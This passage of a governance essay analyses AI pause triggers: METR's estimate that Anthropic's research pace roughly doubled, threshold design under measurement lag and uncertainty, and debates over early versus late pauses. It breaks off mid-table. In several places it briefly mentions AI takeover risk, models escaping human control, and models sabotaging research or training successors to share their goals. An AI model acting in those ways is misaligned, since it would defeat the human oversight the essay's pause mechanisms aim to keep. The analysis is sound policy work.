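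Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the first version of its prospectus, on October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amended version on November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

### METR's assessment of November 5

METR published its *Independent Assessment* on the same day as its review of the August report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29 and included about fifteen interviews. That staff time comes to roughly half a year's work for one person. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

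The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and data on staffing, computing power and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on the company's records of how they performed.

Using the dates on which models became available to most Anthropic employees, METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz reports that adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. From the public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and then continued at the old rate.

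METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report METR's estimates as follows.

| What METR estimated | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's internal capability index | 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
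| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about test difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. These figures all concern well-specified tasks, so progress on open-ended work may have sped up less.

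METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80 percent, a figure it called substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

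Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted parts of it, including its forecasts for future models. According to METR, Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed the line

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material, concluded on November 6 that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra reasoned that capabilities were improving at about twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and that AI was plausibly the reason.

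That reading uses one of the policy's two baselines. The other is the rate Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI, and it is harder to double on METR's figures. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, other factors alone would have raised it to 1.2. The threshold would then be 2.4, and the actual pace would be only 1.7 times the baseline. If AI caused less than half of the increase, as Tadepalli's adjustment implies, the ratio would be about 1.3 or lower. But if the pace has reached 3, the top of METR's range, and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the ratio would be 2.1, which is above the threshold.

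The acceleration factor also depends on the baseline period. METR compared recent progress with an average over about nineteen months, while the policy specifies the fastest sustained rate. Brinsa notes that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. A baseline from the company's fastest earlier period would then give a smaller factor.

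Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and one of the two people who decide, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a reply on X. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that the size of the effect was hard to determine. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up.

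Four days after Cotra's post, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner reports that the company based this on forecasts and its general pace, not on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

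The difference could matter because the promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold. The filing does not specify a model, a forecast pace or a date, so outsiders cannot tell whether this first condition for a delay now holds. A drafter can avoid this confusion by tying the obligation to the company's pace of progress rather than to a particular model.

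People could also dispute the policy's second part, which concerns what caused the doubling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. A trigger based on pace alone might have taken effect then, even though a new kind of model had caused the speed-up.

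Whether that would have been a false alarm depends on the trigger's purpose. If the trigger is meant to catch runaway progress, the drafter needs to know whether AI is improving AI, since a single new technique may bring only a temporary gain. The cause matters less if the trigger is meant to stop a promise from becoming too hard to keep, because faster progress raises the stakes of a pause whether it comes from AI or from better methods people invented. A drafter with only the second purpose could drop the causation test and instead require the faster pace to last several months.

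### How much lower the threshold must be

A slope averages the pace over the period it covers. If Anthropic's pace rose steadily from October 2025 to October 2026, METR's figure of 1.9 matches the pace around April 2026, the midpoint, and the pace was higher by the time METR published.

Analysis and review add to the delay. Anthropic published its August report about a month after July 15, the date it covered. METR's finding that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold came out almost four months after July 15. In that time, a company working at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in more than seven months.

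The ordinary schedule for risk reports could allow a longer gap. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and each may leave out the 30 days before publication. A speed-up that begins just after one report's cut-off date may not appear in a report for seven months. The company must publish an earlier analysis if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but a speed-up becomes visible only across several models.

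Suppose a drafter wants a pause to begin by the time the acceleration factor reaches 2. The factor starts at 1 and rises in a straight line, reaching 2 after 12 months. The company measures its slope over the latest six months, then takes another three months to analyse the result, have it checked and decide. To pause in month 12, it has to use data from months 3 to 9. The factor averaged 1.5 over those months, so the threshold has to be 1.5.

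If the drafter sets the threshold at 2 instead, the measured slope reaches it in month 15 and the pause begins in month 18. The factor will be 2.5 by the time the pause begins if it has kept rising at the same rate.

As long as the rise has lasted for the whole measuring period, the rule is

threshold = *A* − *g* × (*W*/2 + *D*),

where *A* is the acceleration factor at which the pause should begin, *g* is how much the factor rises each month, *W* is the length of the measuring period in months, and *D* is the number of months needed for analysis and a decision. The table gives the necessary threshold for a pause at a factor of 2, with three months for the decision. Where the measuring period began before the speed-up, the figures include those earlier months at the old pace.

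| Time for the factor to rise from 1 to 2 | 3 months of data | 6 months of data | 12 months of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.81 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| 12 months | 1.63 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| 6 months | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

If the speed-up is gradual, lowering the threshold modestly is enough. If the pace doubles within six months, a company using a year of data would have to pause when its measured pace was only 6 percent above normal, an increase it could not distinguish from ordinary variation. In that case, a slope is useless as an early trigger, and the drafter needs an indicator that changes sooner.

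Using fewer months of data allows a higher threshold but makes the measurement less precise. If models arrive at a steady rate and the errors in their scores are independent, halving the period makes the error in the slope about 2.8 times as large, because there are half as many models and they span half the time. If most of METR's uncertainty came from the recent slope, a six-month version of its interval would run roughly from 1 to more than 4.

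A trigger at 1.5 would have taken effect by late September 2026 on the public evidence alone, and by the summer if someone outside Anthropic had been able to act on the company's private report. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic publicly estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before his November 9 post. Its private figures had already implied a speed-up of 1.97 for July.

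Anthropic's policy also deals with delay by counting a doubling that the company expects. A forecast can bring a pause forward by months, but forecasts in this field have been poor. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also treated a true fourfold increase in staff speed as very unlikely. A trigger based on these outside forecasts would probably not have been met. The company could use its own forecast instead, but then it could delay the finding by predicting a smaller speed-up.

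### When the range includes the threshold

METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 includes values well below and well above 2. Having more evaluators study the same models might narrow this range a little, but several of the disagreements are between methods that fit the data equally well. A drafter should therefore expect the range to include the threshold for some time, and decide in advance what happens during that period.

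The pause condition can put the burden of proof on either side. One version requires a pause once the evidence shows the pace is above 2. Another requires a pause unless the company can show the pace is below 2. METR's index estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the company could continue under the first version but would have to stop under the second.

The two conditions differ greatly even though they contain the same number. If the interval keeps the same proportions as the estimate rises, its upper end passes 2 when the estimate is about 1.4, but its lower end doesn't pass 2 until the estimate reaches about 2.5. In the example where the factor rises by 1 every year, those two estimates are about 14 months apart.

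Allowing for uncertainty as well as delay lowers the threshold further. In the 12-month example, delay alone lowered it from 2 to 1.5. METR's upper limit is 1.47 times its central estimate, so a company that wanted the same assurance that its true pace had not passed 1.5 would have to pause when its central estimate reached 1.02, which is practically its normal speed.

No threshold removes this problem. Drafters who want an early pause and near-certainty that it won't come late must accept frequent false alarms. If they accept an even chance of being late, they can keep the threshold at 1.5, which corresponds to a labour uplift of about 3 to 4 by the conversions used earlier. Anthropic's staff were already reporting an uplift of that size in April.

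### Who should decide

Anthropic's executives had to judge whether the company had met the threshold while it was preparing to sell shares. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, wrote that the sale, planned for later in November, could be the largest initial public offering ever. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to reach recursive self-improvement, with the company claiming it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. An executive who declared a pause due would be stopping the work that plan depends on.

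Anthropic nevertheless invited METR in and declared the threshold met five days after the assessment. This counts against the suspicion that a company will always deny reaching such a threshold. But the declaration had little downside for Anthropic. If it had required a three-month pause, the same two executives would have had strong reasons to prefer the estimate of 1.4 over 1.9, and they could have credibly defended that choice by citing METR's own range.

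Anthropic may have been more candid because of the prospectus. American investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, whereas a risk report under a voluntary policy carries less legal risk. Another possible motive is that investors may welcome news that research is speeding up. Zinner compared the versions and found that Anthropic admitted on November 2 that it had missed an earlier acceleration, and on November 10 removed the statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

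Moving the decision to the board would help only if the board could resist the people who run the company. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely control Anthropic indefinitely through a special share, and notes that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust.

METR is a better candidate, since it takes no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions, but it depended on Anthropic for the evidence. Anthropic could turn down requests and remove details from the published text, and a company expecting an unwelcome finding could offer less access next time. A drafter who wants an outside judge would have to make access part of the commitment and treat a refusal as meeting the threshold.

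A pause could take effect without disclosure of the redacted data, because an evaluator only has to announce whether the company has met the threshold. METR was free to publish conclusions of that kind while keeping the underlying data private. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator's judgment, but they would no longer have to rely on the company's.

Independent evaluators may also disagree. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year, but even its estimate of the current pace was not unanimous. A pause condition that relies on outside evaluators therefore has to specify whether a majority is enough and whether the company may continue while they are undecided.

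## Choosing between an early trigger and a later one

Drafters have to choose the acceleration factor at which a pause should begin, and they cannot do so by measurement alone. A developer is more likely to keep a promise to pause early, but an early pause may achieve less because researchers would have weaker models to study and to help with their work. It is already too late for Anthropic to pause before AI speeds up its research at all. The public argument in autumn 2026 has mostly been about whether to stop at roughly the present pace or wait until AI is far more capable.

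### Stopping well before the edge

One popular plan would have a company convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company halts development until it has addressed their concerns. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is can go over it, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

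Westover then imagines a magic box that can tell without error whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company that stopped only when the box gave a warning would still run a risk, because someone could steal a nearly dangerous model, or the recipe for it, and deploy it elsewhere. The company would also find it hard to coordinate with other companies and countries, because outsiders have little reason to believe a promise to stop once things become dangerous, whereas stopping now shows that a company is serious. And because a conditional pause has no date, it may surprise people and leave too little time for an international agreement.

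No such box exists. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under great pressure to let development continue. Companies might then carry on as dangerously as before, but with the auditors' approval.

A better design can answer some of these objections. The trouble with safety cases doesn't affect a trigger based on the measured pace of research. Evaluators could reduce the surprise by publishing that pace every few months. Because the brakes are unreliable, a drafter can leave a margin by lowering the threshold. But theft remains a problem however well the trigger works, because the company has more worth stealing every month until the trigger takes effect.

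Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues for pausing now, and the risk of theft is central to his case. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where he spoke as a private citizen, he put the chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate that putting this protection in place would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into OpenAI's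 and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work.

Christiano expects that slowing down during a rapid acceleration would be "very costly and painful", partly because of theft. In the earlier example, a leader six months ahead still had a three-month lead after a three-month pause. If a rival steals all its work just before the pause, the leader starts with no lead and ends up three months behind. A developer that knows its security is poor therefore has a good reason to break a promise to pause late. If it pauses earlier and uses the time to improve its security, it gives up three months but makes the rest of its lead harder to steal. An early pause is useful in this way even if the models are too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them.

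Westover concedes that it might be better to pause later, once AI can help with security. Suppose the security work would take 12 months with today's models, but half as long with models available in six months. A company that waited for those models would finish on the same date as one that started now, and would pause for six months instead of 12. But it would be poorly protected for the first six months, while creating more that was worth stealing. A company could also start the security work without pausing, but its staff would then have to protect systems that kept changing.

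Christiano admits that few people share his view. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, so he sees disagreement inside the companies as a bigger obstacle than competition between them.

Forecasts of short timelines add to the case for acting early. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes. Jurkovic thinks that in many scenarios where the leading company doesn't solve alignment during the acceleration, avoiding a catastrophe would require a pause or aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz agrees that no good plan can assume there is more time than this, but also warns against plans that fail if the decisive events don't come in 2027. A company that used its whole lead on a pause in 2027 would have no lead left for another pause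 if the danger came in 2030.

### What a later pause could achieve

The benefit of extra time depends on what people can do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception. Studying their alignment, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities.

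This is a good reason to think a trigger in 2023 would have been too early, at least for alignment research. But other work depended less on the models. Companies could have improved their security, and governments could have developed ways to check that other countries were obeying a treaty. Amodei thinks the models are now worth studying, and he doesn't use the argument to recommend further delay. He wants companies to slow down, though without halting training.

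Anyone who uses this argument to recommend waiting needs to say when the waiting should end. Each year's models will probably be more informative than the previous year's, so a developer could postpone a pause every year for the same reason. The argument supports a particular trigger only if, at some point, another generation of models would add more danger than insight.

A later pause could also benefit from AI doing the safety work. The speed-up alone doesn't change the length of a company's lead, but it may change how much the company can do in that time. If AI made alignment research five times as fast, a three-month pause would be enough for 15 months' work at the old pace. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers such help very important because human alignment researchers are few and slow, but points out that even AI researchers need enough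 time. More capable models may also be harder to align, which would add to the work. And people would have to trust the models doing this work before they had finished working out how to make models trustworthy.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, sets out a plan that depends on this kind of help. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", a strategy that Alexander opposes. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but the plan is for a world in which nobody can arrange one. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would keep racing until they were on the brink of superintelligence, then pause together and use their most advanced models for alignment research for as long as their joint lead lasted. With a two-month lead over the nearest careless rival, they would have two months before they had to release the result. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard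 to think of a better one for that world.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan amounts in practice to accelerating, because the careful companies have to widen their lead as much as they can now to have more time for the pause at the end. He also objects to the reasoning, because any company can regard itself as the responsible one that has to win. If several do, they all race, and the careful companies may reach the final pause with a smaller lead than they planned.

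The plan also depends on competitors keeping a promise when being first matters most. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that such a promise is easier to obtain than an immediate pause. To keep it, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence, including evidence about what its rivals will do, and companies tend not to do that.

Irving's alternative is a limited pause by one company. The company would stop its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move staff to alignment and product work. Because it would be acting alone, it could define the pause to suit its existing teams. If the pause didn't lead others to stop, it would resume training. The company could lose a few months, but it would know roughly how much it was risking before it began.

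Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agrees with part of the case for waiting. He has said the best time to halt would probably be at about the capability level he expected AI to reach in early 2027. He doesn't think a short pause in the last few years would have been useful by itself, and he would have supported one mainly because it would have made later pauses much more likely. But since nobody was close to coordinating a global pause within a year, he favoured stopping as soon as possible.

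Habryka's position makes sense if nobody can control exactly when a pause begins. If stopping a year early gives up some research opportunities but stopping a year late means losing control of the models, someone who might miss by a year in either direction should aim well before the ideal point. A drafter who wanted to use Habryka's capability level would still have to define it in measurable terms, since he identified it only by the date when he expected models to reach it.

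Public support may also grow with time. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) includes the argument that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake if companies paused now. Carlsmith similarly thinks political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. But late support might lead to a cruder pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, doubts that politicians will trust AI companies to automate some of their research and then slow down "at just the right time". If officials become alarmed before anyone has worked out a better method, he expects them to shut down one or two laboratories or ban the deployment of new models.

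### Objections to pausing at any time

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that the AI industry would never recover its momentum. On this view, recent progress has depended on rapidly growing investment, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little funding, in which progress would depend on the gradual improvement of chips. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of a very long stop low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could be so useful to them.

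wolajacy's concern is more plausible for a long pause across the industry than for three months at one company. It may also be a reason to pause sooner. As companies borrow more money in the expectation of uninterrupted growth, a pause is likely to frighten their lenders more. Someone who thinks a pause will eventually be necessary would then do less damage by pausing before the debts have grown.

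Another common objection is that China would carry on. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on December 2 that "development is paramount". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have pushed back, but that people working in technology and policy there are more sceptical than hostile, much like their American counterparts.

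The risk from Chinese competition depends on how far ahead the American companies are. According to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Westover puts the American lead at several months and argues that it is larger than it seems because much Chinese progress depends on American progress. Both figures can be right, since a small difference in scores may take months to close. If Westover is right about the source of China's progress, an American pause would also slow Chinese developers.

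Even so, a lead of several months is much shorter than the one or two extra years Amodei has in mind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably requires international coordination. No company can gain that much time from its lead alone. On either view, much of the value of a pause by one company or country depends on whether others join.

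Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. In his second essay on the subject, Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

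An early pause leaves more time for negotiations, but it may be less persuasive. A large sacrifice is good evidence of serious intentions because an insincere company or government would be unwilling to make it. If an early pause is attractive because it requires giving up little, Chinese officials may not regard it as much of a sacrifice.

Leicht's main objection is that a country could halt AI progress and then restart in a worse position, which he calls a "blunder". *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to one of his earlier essays, lists three present advantages that he thinks a pause could put at risk: several developers are competing, democracies control the supply of chips, and there is little unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump in capabilities. The reply objects that he treats a pause as replacing the current course of AI development with a random one, and opposes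 it because he considers the current course better than average. That description fits a very long pause, but after a three-month pause most of the same companies would still be competing for chips from the same suppliers.

A sudden jump is a more realistic danger if the pause is only partial. *We're Not Ready*, an essay from the early debate about responsible scaling policies, warned that people who advocated an immediate pause might get a ban on large training runs that still allowed better algorithms and more hardware. If algorithmic efficiency and computing power each tripled every year, effective compute would grow ninefold a year. The first training run after a six-month ban of this kind could then use three times as much effective compute as the last one before the ban. If the companies also stopped improving their algorithms, as Christiano wants, the increase would be only about 1.7-fold.

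Waiting makes a partial pause riskier. If six months of accumulated improvements would allow a threefold jump at one rate of progress, they would allow a ninefold jump at twice that rate. A late pause therefore has to cover research on algorithms, which Carlsmith considers much harder to monitor than access to computing power.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports making it possible to restrain AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears, which he calls "building the brakes". He argues that people who admit that survival might require a long delay, but reject any restraint, are in effect planning to die if it does. But he also thinks that international controls might concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and that a badly run slowdown could cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

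He also distinguishes stopping AI development from deciding when it may continue. Countries could agree to stop without settling who would judge whether the next model was safe. But if they couldn't maintain the stop for long, they would soon have to settle that question, and doing so might require sharing algorithms and other secrets with one another. This is a reason to start preparing early even for a late pause.

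### A rule for comparing triggers

One way to compare triggers is to estimate

(chance that the developer honours the pause) × (value of the pause if honoured) − (expected cost of false alarms).

Suppose an early pause is worth 1 and the developer would honour it 60 percent of the time, so its expected value is 0.6. Suppose also that a later pause is worth 3, because researchers would have better models to study and more help from AI. If we ignore false alarms, the later trigger has the higher expected value when the developer would honour it more than 20 percent of the time, since 0.2 × 3 is also 0.6.

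Early triggers are more likely to cause false alarms because they rely on weaker evidence. A needless pause shrinks the developer's lead, gives it an excuse to rewrite the commitment, and delays any good the technology would have done. Even a short delay in medical research can matter to patients, as it did for Amodei's father, who died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later.

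Grace thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. That may well be true of a single needless delay, if the alternative is a serious risk of catastrophe. The claim is less clearly true when a false alarm makes the developer refuse to pause for a real danger later.

The next table shows how often the developer would have to honour the later pause for the later trigger to be the better choice. The last column assumes that the early trigger has a 50% chance of causing a needless pause with a loss of 0.4, for an expected loss of 0.2, and that the later trigger causes no false alarms.

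| Value of the later pause | Ignoring false alarms | With early false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | More than 40% | More than 27% |
| 2 | More than 30% | More than 20% |
| 3 | More than 20% | More than 13% |
| 10 | More than 6% | More than 4% |

Nobody knows the true percentages, but the comparison depends mainly on their ratio. If the later pause is worth three times as much, and false alarms are negligible, the early trigger is better only if the developer is more than three times as likely to honour an early pause as a late one. A gap that large is possible because the stakes of a late pause are higher. But Anthropic withdrew its promise well before it declared the twofold threshold met, so the chance of honouring an early pause may also be far below 60 percent.

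The later pause might also come too late, because of slow measurements or a sudden speed-up. If the chance of this is one in three, the pause's expected value falls from 3 to 2, and the developer would have to honour it more than 30 percent of the time for it to be the better choice. Westover's unreliable brakes therefore matter even to someone confident that the company will try to stop.

The rule can mislead if it uses averages, because a developer may be more willing to pause when the danger is obvious. For example, suppose that in half of all cases the evidence of danger is clear, the later pause is worth 6, and the developer honours it 30 percent of the time. In the other half, the pause is worth nothing and the developer never honours it. Multiplying the average value of 3 by the average 15 percent chance of honouring it gives 0.45, which is less than the 0.6 from the early pause. But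 the true expected value of the later pause is 0.5 × 0.3 × 6 = 0.9, which is more than 0.6.

The opposite error occurs if the worst dangers are hard to see. Christiano worries that developers aren't yet good enough at assessing risk to notice when things are starting to go wrong. They might then pause when the warning signs are obvious but the danger is moderate, and continue when a pause would have been most valuable. An automation trigger helps because it doesn't require anyone to recognize the danger.

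A developer can also pause more than once. Suppose an early pause is worth 1 and uses up half of the developer's lead, so that a later pause can last only half as long and is worth 1.5 instead of 3. The developer should still take the early pause unless it is more than two-thirds likely to honour the later one. Few people who expect a race would be that confident. An early pause could also make a later one more likely, by improving security and giving the developer practice in stopping.

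Alexander worries about the opposite effect, and argues that campaigning for companies to stop now makes a successful late pause less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that people should prepare for a world without a global pause, but tentatively expects reasonable advocacy for an early stop to help in that world too. The danger Alexander describes is greater if careful employees leave the leading companies, because a late pause depends on those companies having good alignment teams and managers who want to stop.

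### A ladder of triggers

If developers can pause more than once, a commitment can have several triggers, starting with mild duties and ending with a full stop. Leicht recommends combining resource limits, safety standards and speed limits in sequence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei proposes for legislation, which range from risk assessments and outside audits to evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei doesn't tie these principles to successive levels of research automation, but someone drafting a commitment could.

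The following ladder is an illustration, using the indicators discussed earlier.

| Measurement | Duty | Likely cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff get twice as much work done | Admit outside evaluators and publish the pace of progress regularly | Some staff time |
| Overall progress is 1.5 times as fast | Complete agreed security work and restrict research use of the newest models | Somewhat slower research |
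| Overall progress is twice as fast | Pause capability research for three months, then resume if rivals haven't joined | Up to three months of the lead |
| Overall progress is three times as fast | Stop until outside evaluators approve a restart | Much of the lead, or all of it |

By the estimates already described, Anthropic would have reached the first level by April 2026, the second by late September and the third in November. The evaluators would have had about seven months to learn how the company worked before it had to stop anything. Companies and governments would also have had warning of a pause, which addresses Westover's concern about surprise.

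The early duties are light enough that false alarms are tolerable, and they are useful even if the developer never reaches the last level. They could also make the developer more likely to honour the full pause. Evaluators already inside the company could see whether it was complying, so it would be harder to break the commitment quietly. Better security would reduce the chance that pausing gave the lead to a thief. If these changes raised the chance that the developer honoured the full pause from 10 to 25 percent, and an honoured pause was worth 3, the expected value of the commitment would rise from 0.3 to 0.75.

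But the original problem returns at the last level, where the developer has to give up the most when its research is fastest. Its earlier good behaviour doesn't reduce how much it has to give up. Schelling's series of small promises has the same weakness, because breaking the last promise may not put any later one at risk. A developer could keep all the easy promises, benefit from the reputation they brought, and then break the hard one.

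Mild duties could become an argument against stopping, because executives might cite the evaluators and the completed security work as evidence that a full stop was no longer needed. They might be right, but this could also be the stamp of approval that Westover fears. The company could also remove a level before reaching it, as Anthropic did when it deleted its earlier research threshold in the February rewrite.

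A drafter can reduce this problem by moving the full stop down to the third level and requiring outside approval to go beyond it. The decision would then come while the stakes were lower, and the company would need permission to continue instead of having to decide to stop. Executives would have less to gain from ignoring a refusal at twice the old pace of research than at three times, but they could still ignore it if the promise were purely voluntary.

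## Choosing what the trigger requires and making it hold

A pause can mean stopping all work on better models or just starting one training run late. A milder requirement burdens the developer less, so *C* is smaller and the developer is more likely to keep its promise, but the promise may then cause very little delay. Drafters therefore need to know how much delay each requirement produces.

### How each requirement slows research

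A full halt stops the whole feedback loop between better models and faster research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest enforcing a halt by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave no chips for experiments or training. They see the halt as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready. This would cost a company less than leaving its chips idle, because it could sell the extra computing power.

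Delaying a training run holds up only the step that turns new ideas into a new model. Researchers keep improving their algorithms and data in the meantime, which can lead to the sudden jump described in the previous section. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls these unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that they could be stolen.

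During a waiting period, researchers keep using the previous model. A ban on using models below a certain age works the same way but usually lasts longer. Lifland and Halstead's group suggests nine months, which would also delay the point at which models are capable enough to sabotage research or train their successors to share their goals.

Anthropic's labour uplift gives a rough idea of how much these rules would slow research. The staff estimates described earlier put it at about 12 in early November, doubling about every four and a half months. The table assumes that newer models caused all this growth and that, without the rules, staff would use each model as soon as its training ended. It also uses Greenblatt's formula for software progress and holds computing power constant.

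| Minimum age of models used in research | Labour uplift | Software progress, compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 100% |
| 14 days | 11.2 | 96% |
| 60 days | 8.9 | 85% |
| 90 days | 7.6 | 78% |
| 9 months | 3 | 47% |

Beyond these immediate effects, slower research delays the next model, so the total delay grows for as long as the rule applies.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, also consider a freeze, which bars every model above a chosen capability level from research. Labour uplift would then stop rising, unless the company ran more copies of the permitted models or found better ways to use them.

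A research compute cap limits both experiments and the AI models that help to run them, since both need chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping research at 15 percent of a company's computing power. The company in its example starts with 64 percent in research, so the cap would leave it with less than a quarter of its former research computing. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would fall to about half its former pace if labour stayed the same. If AI did all the labour and its chips were also cut to a quarter, progress would fall to about a quarter of its former pace.

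The effect of a fixed cap fades as the company buys more chips. If its total computing power tripled every year, research would be back to its pre-cap computing power after about 16 months. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons. A cap that stays at 15 percent cuts research computing once and then lets it grow at the old rate, so on that model the percentage would have to keep falling to slow progress permanently. But the model assumes that AI can't keep accelerating its own research without more chips, and many supporters of a cap fear that kind of acceleration most.

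Some discoveries also need little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing power went into developing 36 training improvements used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The analysis suggests that caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. However, the computing needs of the more demanding innovations have doubled every year, so a cap may restrict research more in future. A cap would also restrict more of the thinking in a company where AI does much of it.

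### How much time each requirement buys

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has estimated the effect of several of these requirements. Lifland gives the figures for waiting periods and the training delay, and Larsen and Dean give the figure for the cap. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development.

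| Requirement | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to a training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
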